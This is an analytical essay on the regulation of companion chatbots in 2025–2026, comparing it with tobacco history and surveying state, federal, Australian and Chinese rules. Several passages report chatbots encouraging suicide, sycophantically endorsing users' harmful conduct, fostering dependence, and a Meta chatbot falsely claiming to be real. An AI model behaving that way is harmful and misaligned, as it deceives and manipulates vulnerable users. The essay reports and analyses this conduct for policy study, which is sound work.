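The evidence was strong long before that. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer had never smoked, against 27 of the others. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer:

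(647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) ≈ 14

Tobacco faced some rules during the next 59 years. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. But it left tobacco out of its laws on dangerous consumer products and toxic chemicals, and no federal agency could regulate what cigarettes contained. How long regulation took therefore depends on whether one counts to the first warning or to the first regulator with power over the product itself.

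Lung cancer usually appears after decades of smoking, and each death looks like a private illness. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop within months, but it is harder to count because nobody keeps a register of people who have stopped seeing their friends, as doctors do for cancer deaths when they fill in death certificates. Researchers may therefore need longer to measure the gradual effects of companion chatbots, even if those effects appear sooner.

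Cigarette companies also disputed the cause. In 1954 they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the research and promised more of it, and in a 1969 memo the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". People argued for decades over a fourteenfold difference, so the chatbot trials, with differences of a few hundredths of a point, leave much more room for argument. But independent researchers share the doubts about companions, so a chatbot company that asks for better evidence is not necessarily copying the tobacco industry. It would be if it hid what its own data showed.

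In court, tobacco companies argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and the printed warning helped their case. A regular reminder that a chatbot is not human could help its maker in the same way. The tobacco companies' argument weakened as people accepted that nicotine was addictive and that most smokers had started young. David Kessler, who led the FDA in the 1990s, called smoking a "pediatric disease" and aimed his proposed rules largely at sales and advertising to minors. Critics of companion apps also emphasise dependence and children, but they have much less evidence of addiction than he had.

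The tobacco industry was well organised and had the support of farmers and legislators from tobacco-growing states. AI companies are richer but have no comparable group of supporters, and they don't all want the same thing. Google has asked for federal rules on how chatbots treat children. In 2009 the largest American cigarette company, Philip Morris, supported the FDA bill, while its competitors complained that restrictions on advertising would protect the market leader. A similar split among AI companies could bring a chatbot law sooner, but the law might then favour the companies that can most easily afford to comply.

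The FDA had tried to act without a new law. Cigarette companies made no medical claims, so in 1996 the agency used their internal research to argue that the companies intended nicotine to affect the body, which would make it a drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not given the FDA this authority. Officials could use a chatbot company's internal documents to make a similar argument about a companion app. The company would probably answer that Congress deliberately excluded wellness software from device law in 2016.

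Leaks of tobacco documents in the 1990s also turned the public against the companies, much as the detectives had turned it against General Motors. Where deaths were common and scattered, evidence of a company's misconduct helped create the pressure for regulation that a sudden disaster created for drugs. The lawsuits against chatbot companies could produce such evidence, if it exists. But the FDA did not get authority over tobacco until about 15 years after the leaks.

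### What this suggests for companion and care AI

The first rules for companion chatbots did not take unusually long. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and California enacted a chatbot law a year later. Congress had acted on earlier products 3 to 8 months after the elixir poisonings, the thalidomide reports and the General Motors scandal, but it took 16 months after the Dalkon Shield hearing.

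If past regulation is a guide, the first rules should address the kinds of harm suffered by the victims in the news. Bernstein finds that most laws and bills on AI companions deal with missing guardrails, such as those against encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting minors. A smaller group deals with designs that foster dependence or with the loss of human relationships. This roughly fits the expected pattern, since the best-known victims are teenagers who died by suicide.

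Lonely adults and older people who use care AI will probably wait longer for regulation. Any harm to them is gradual and hard to separate from the loneliness or illness that led them to the product. Even a widely reported death may not speed up regulation, as Thongbue Wongbandue's case suggests. Nobody can say how long the wait will be, because the cases here range from 18 months to more than half a century. If legislatures restricted designs that make adults dependent before any scandal over those designs, that would count against this prediction.

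Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, so legislators who want to act after the next death will have plenty of drafts to choose from. But companions have no federal agency like the FDA of the 1930s or 1970s, whose officials considered the product their responsibility, collected evidence about it and kept pushing for a bill between scandals. The food additive laws suggest that such officials can sometimes get a law passed without a disaster.

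Waiting also makes approval systems harder to introduce, because regulators have to decide what to do about products already on sale. Hutt recalled that the 1958 law gave makers of existing food additives three years to get approval, an unrealistic deadline that Congress had to extend twice. After the 1962 law, the FDA had to review 8,000 applications for older drugs, and in 2010 it still had not settled the status of 20 products. Britain's law at first covered only new drugs, so Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that many people suspected of causing birth defects, could stay in use without a fresh review. Officials did not finish checking the older drugs until 1990. If Congress ever requires approval for companion apps, it will have to decide whether the hundreds already on sale must pass the same test, and what happens to their users in the meantime.

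## How companion chatbots came to be regulated in 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on how companion chatbots behave, though no American legislature had required official approval for them. Fraser and colleagues describe a switch from "low-risk" application to regulated product and call the response unusually rapid, but no single government changed its policy that fast. The low-risk treatment comes from the European Union's AI Act, which still imposes few requirements on companion chatbots. The new rules came from Australia, California and New York, which had no earlier policy on them. New York's legislature passed its law in May 2025 as part of the state budget and gave companies until November to comply.

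The governments also had different reasons. Legislators in California and New York were responding to teenagers' suicides and took advice from victims' parents and their lawyers. Australia was already restricting what children could see online and had decided to keep under-16s off social media. Its eSafety Commissioner can make an industry write a code of conduct and can then enforce it, so Australia did not need a separate statute for chatbots.

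### What the first three sets of rules require

Fraser and colleagues sort the rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep some users out or stop a chatbot from producing certain content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Accountability measures let outsiders check on the company or punish it.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
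| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Access and content | A protocol for detecting talk of suicide and referring users to crisis services | A similar protocol, plus measures against sexual content for known minors | Age checks if the risk of harmful content is high, and age checks or other safeguards if it is medium |
| Relationship | A notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours | A notice if a reasonable person might be misled, and for known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break | Almost nothing explicit |
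| Accountability | The attorney general can sue | Injured users can sue, and companies report yearly to the state from July 2027 | Complaints, yearly reports and fines of up to A$49.9 million |

Both American laws bar a company from offering its chatbot to anyone, adult or child, without a crisis protocol. Under California's 2025 law, an injured Californian can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119* (2026). Fraser and colleagues write that New York's law also lets victims sue, but the enacted text leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

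The notices are based on the idea that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum saw something like this in the 1960s, when people reacted socially to his very simple chatbot, Eliza. But Fraser and colleagues point out that users can know a chatbot is artificial and still feel strongly about it, much as someone might choose to get absorbed in a game. They still support the notices, which have little downside and may help a few people.

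Content rules have a similar limit, because filters catch single messages but not gradual dependence. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI has gone further here than any of the three governments. Its published measures include moving a distressed user to a less emotive model and alerting parents, and it has proposed calling emergency services if a parent cannot step in. But nobody outside the company can see how well these measures work or stop OpenAI from dropping them.

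Australia's code is strongest on accountability. Companies must assess their risks in writing, employ trust and safety staff, take complaints and answer the regulator's questions. The code also covers the sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to obey Australian law. This gives the regulator some control over small foreign developers.

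Fraser and colleagues judge the Australian approach the most balanced of the three and a promising template. One of them, Raffaele Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses. They based their judgement on reading the rules and did not measure what chatbots did after the rules were introduced. As written, Australia's rules provide the most oversight but address attachment the least, even though attachment is the feature that distinguishes companions from other software.

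### From two states to twelve

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The organisation had counted 98 in 34 states when it published *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) as the legislative sessions began.

Most of those bills failed. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by three DLA Piper lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), lists the twelve states that had companion laws on 1 September. Ten of them had joined California and New York that year. California and New York then passed further laws in the autumn, so at least 12 of the 2026 bills seem to have succeeded, or about one in ten. The success rate for AI bills generally is similar. MLex reported that fewer than 10% of the AI bills the Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025 became law, and that five of those laws concerned chatbots.

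The success rate per bill is a little misleading, however, because legislators in one state often introduce several rival bills and need to pass only one. Twelve states enacted a law in 2026, about a third of the 37 where legislators had introduced a bill. That is fast progress for a product that hardly any legislature had discussed two years earlier.

Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* cites a wider count of 464 bills since 2025, in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and reports that more than half of those states have enacted at least one law. This count includes bills on AI in health care, so it is a less useful measure of companion chatbot regulation.

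All twelve companion laws require a company to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten of them add protections for minors, typically against sexual content, rewards for staying longer and emotional manipulation. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's do not. Beyond this the states differ a good deal:

- Washington forbids a chatbot to tell any user, of any age, that it is human.
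- Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding what happens when a user keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given them a crisis line.
- Colorado and Georgia make companies estimate users' ages, where most states act only on what a company knows or should know.
- Connecticut bans offering minors a companion if its maker could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

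Of the twelve American laws on companion chatbots, only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September. The other nine take effect in 2027.

### The stricter laws of autumn 2026

California's second law, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires the company to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

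Under the draft that the Assembly committee analysed in July, a child could talk to a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changed the setting. The chatbot would by default delete each conversation within 48 hours, so it could not build up the long-term memory that makes it feel like a companion. A parent with a linked account would receive an alert within 12 hours if the child seemed at substantial risk. Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left 10,000 children without the safeguards could owe up to $50 million.

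New York followed on 28 October 2026, when its governor signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A companion may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The attorney general can ask a court to award damages or shut the chatbot down. Companies must check users' ages. They must offer at least one method that does not need a government document, and delete the data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

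These two laws regulate the relationship itself, and Fraser and colleagues had found little regulation of this kind in 2025. The laws also show why earlier legislators required only notices and crisis lines. Justine Gluck, who co-writes the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She thinks it is hard to say "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a tutor that praises a child's essay is in some sense flattering the child. California's July draft tried to solve this by banning only "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning validation that serves to keep the user engaged and is likely to impair their autonomy. Companies would find that hard to test for before launch.

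### Congress, the FTC and the attempts at override

Several federal bills would cover the same ground. The GUARD Act would keep AI companions from minors altogether. The milder CHATBOT Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Tech Policy Press describes two others. The Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from training models on minors' data, and the KIDS Act, a package of bills, would stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. None appears to have become law by early December.

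The FTC's September 2025 inquiry has not produced rules either. The commission ordered seven companies to provide information for a study, without accusing any of them of breaking the law. It does not seem to have published its findings. That isn't unusual, since its study of social media companies began with similar orders in December 2020 and took until September 2024. State officials have pressed harder. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including the developers of Replika and Character.AI. They called flattering and delusional replies "dark patterns", and asked for safety tests before launch and procedures to recall a chatbot that cannot be fixed. The letter created no new duty, but the attorneys general can sue under existing consumer laws.

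Congress has failed to set rules for companion chatbots, and some of its members and the president have tried to stop states from setting their own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the ABA Journal, federal agencies may withhold some funding from states that keep laws the task force has challenged. Roy Wyman, a privacy lawyer the journal interviewed, expected court fights over the wording.

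An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier. No state chatbot law seems to have been struck down in a federal challenge so far. The order also called for a federal law to override state laws, but directed officials not to propose overriding those on child safety. Most of what the states have passed on companion chatbots would fit that exception, though the parts that protect adults might not.

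China has proposed rules for the whole country, while an American company will soon have to comply with a dozen different state laws. China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI in December 2025, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft would have required services to remind users to pause after two hours, hand the conversation to a human when someone threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

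### Who shaped the texts

California's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2025. SB 243 became law. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or sexual talk. LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reported in September that technology groups favoured SB 243, even though it let citizens sue. They apparently would rather risk lawsuits about a few specific duties than accept a general ban based on what a chatbot might do. A language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, so a company could rarely be sure that its product was incapable of a harmful reply.

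The campaign group Tech Oversight California estimated that technology companies and their allies spent at least $2.5 million in the first half of 2025 lobbying against AB 1064 and similar bills. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October, saying it could unintentionally amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. The industry had made a similar argument, but the argument has some merit, so the similarity doesn't show that lobbying persuaded him. Connecticut has since enacted a test very similar to the vetoed one, and from 2027 it will become clear whether companies stop offering chatbots to minors or find a way to comply.

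In early 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the legislature, and the two organizations dropped it. According to the committee's analysis, SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill build on the measure's framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, wrote AB 1064 and co-wrote the parallel bill, so the analysis is not a neutral account of the need for the bills. OpenAI supported the final law and said it combined strong protections with access to useful tools.

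A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators made it less prescriptive. TechNet, a trade group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The last objection deserves some weight, because OpenAI can afford yearly audits but a company with ten employees may not be able to. A strict law could therefore leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Still, if audits protect children from large companies' chatbots, they would presumably protect them from small companies' chatbots too.

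In other states the dispute was about Google. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's SB 1546, which had passed shortly before. All six were structured much like Oregon's, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also restricted who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Google publicly supported three of the bills, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's at a hearing.

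Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, went further in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, calling Colorado's HB 1263 "a bill written by Google lobbyists". The similarity of the bills is weaker evidence than it may look, because state legislators constantly copy each other. The Colorado sponsor, Sean Camacho, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he had taken parts of his bill from other states. Advocates also circulate templates, such as the *People-First Chatbot Bill* from EPIC, a privacy group that wants the law to treat chatbots as products. But copying from Oregon would not explain why several states added similar exemptions that Oregon lacked, so somebody probably supplied that wording. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, told Transformer that he had seen no model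 bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

The companies had reasons for these changes. Bagchi said nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading their privacy, so a law that holds companies responsible for users they merely suspect are minors pushes them to collect more data on everyone. Business groups have long argued that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous cases. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a campaign group, worried instead that if a weak law passed, legislators would feel they had fixed the problem and move on.

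By September, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho had enacted their bills, and Nebraska had passed chatbot rules through a different bill. Arizona was not among them. The texts had changed before passage, not always as the industry wanted. Colorado's final law requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, which is more than the original bills required. Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business chatbots or narrow functions, which suggests that its exemption for chatbots inside other services was dropped. Google influenced the debate but did not get everything it asked for, even in a state where it had asked in person.

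### How a few words change who is covered

Whether a law covers ChatGPT as well as dedicated companion apps depends on how it defines a companion chatbot. New York's 2025 law excludes tools that their makers "primarily" design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. California's excludes those used "only" for such purposes. Since people use ChatGPT for more than work, California's law seems to cover it, while Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether New York's does. A student in Buffalo might therefore have no right to a notice or a crisis protocol that a student in Fresno gets from the same program. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid this problem by covering anything that simulates human conversation, but they then need exceptions for uses such as customer service.

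An exemption for chatbots inside larger services can undo a law's broad definition of companion chatbots. The law would cover a companion app that a 15-year-old confides in every night. But if she had the same conversations with an assistant built into her social network, the exemption could exclude that assistant, although it may have more data about her than the app does. Meta and Google would gain the most, since they reach most of their users through other products. It would make more sense to exempt chatbots that can discuss only a few topics, whether or not they are part of a larger service. A chatbot that helps people find a setting on a banking site, for example, doesn't need suicide protocols.

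Wording about age has a similar effect. Arizona's bill protected "an account holder who is a minor", so its extra rules for minors would not cover a child who used a free chatbot without logging in. Hawaii's bill, as of March, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" about age, which gives companies a reason not to look closely at users' ages. Stricter wording would close these gaps, but it would reduce privacy in the way Bagchi describes.

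A private right of action lets people sue under a law even when officials are too busy to enforce it. Under SB 243, a family whose child never got the required reminders could seek $1,000 per violation if they showed that the child had suffered some injury. If a court counted each of 30 evenings as a separate violation, that would be $30,000 plus legal fees, perhaps enough to interest a lawyer in a case where nobody had died. Where only the attorney general can enforce the statute, the same family can file a complaint but must rely on the attorney general to act. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, told Transformer that attorneys general often lack the staff and have to ask for money.

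Families can still bring ordinary product liability suits unless a legislature removes that right. But a statute that lets people sue over a missing safeguard is easier to use, because records show whether a reminder appeared, while the cause of a death is usually disputed.

### What adults and older people get

Supporters of Colorado's law promised safeguards for "users of all ages, but especially youth" (Healthier Colorado, *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk*, 2026). Across the twelve states, adults get the disclosure and the suicide protocol, and several states also bar chatbots from posing as therapists. Colorado extends that rule to doctors, dietitians and lawyers. But almost all the limits on manipulation, dependence and rewards for staying longer are for minors, as are the new laws in California and New York.

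Lawmakers had reasons to limit these protections to minors. Adults can choose their own company, American courts may strike down limits on what a chatbot says to them, and the trials have found little measurable harm to the average adult. But a cutoff at 18 fits some of the evidence poorly. The Assembly committee cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues to support the bill's restriction on flattery. The study found that chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than other people did. One conversation with a flattering chatbot also left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. The committee notes that the danger is not confined to vulnerable groups, yet the bill protects only children from it.

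A notice is probably least useful to the adults who most need protection, since someone who has talked to a Replika companion every night for two years already knows what it is. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability comes from a person's situation, such as isolation or illness, as much as from age, and that anyone can move in and out of it. They would add a general duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' interests. This would cover a widower as well as a teenager. They accept that companies would press for precise limits on their liability, and that Britain started with a broad duty of this kind for online platforms and ended up with a list of specific rules. A narrower option would be to extend to all ages the ban on a few tactics, such as pleading with a user who is trying to leave.

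Older people are the least protected. A person with dementia may forget a notice within minutes, and the next one may not appear for three hours. The crisis protocols cover talk of suicide and, in several states, other emergencies such as violence or an eating disorder, but they would not cover a user who is putting off cancer treatment or sending money to a stranger. Washington's rule is more useful here because it prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be real, as Meta's did to Thongbue Wongbandue. Meta's chatbot ran inside a messaging service, however, so the law might not have covered it in a state that exempted such chatbots.

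Care robots are a partial exception to this neglect. California's 2025 law excludes voice-activated speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke emotional responses. ElliQ, a tabletop robot, is meant to do both, so the law probably covers it. Its maker would need a crisis protocol for older users in California, and would have to notify them that the robot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. Few reasonable people would, and the law makes no separate provision for what someone with dementia would think.

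China's draft rules required services to help older users name an emergency contact, and to notify that contact if the user's life, health or property seemed to be in danger. The draft also barred services from imitating an older user's relatives. No American companion law seems to have anything similar. The closest is California's alert to parents, but legislators could not simply copy it for the adult children of older users, because a competent adult has a right to keep conversations from the family. Letting users choose a contact while they are well enough to decide would avoid most of that difficulty.
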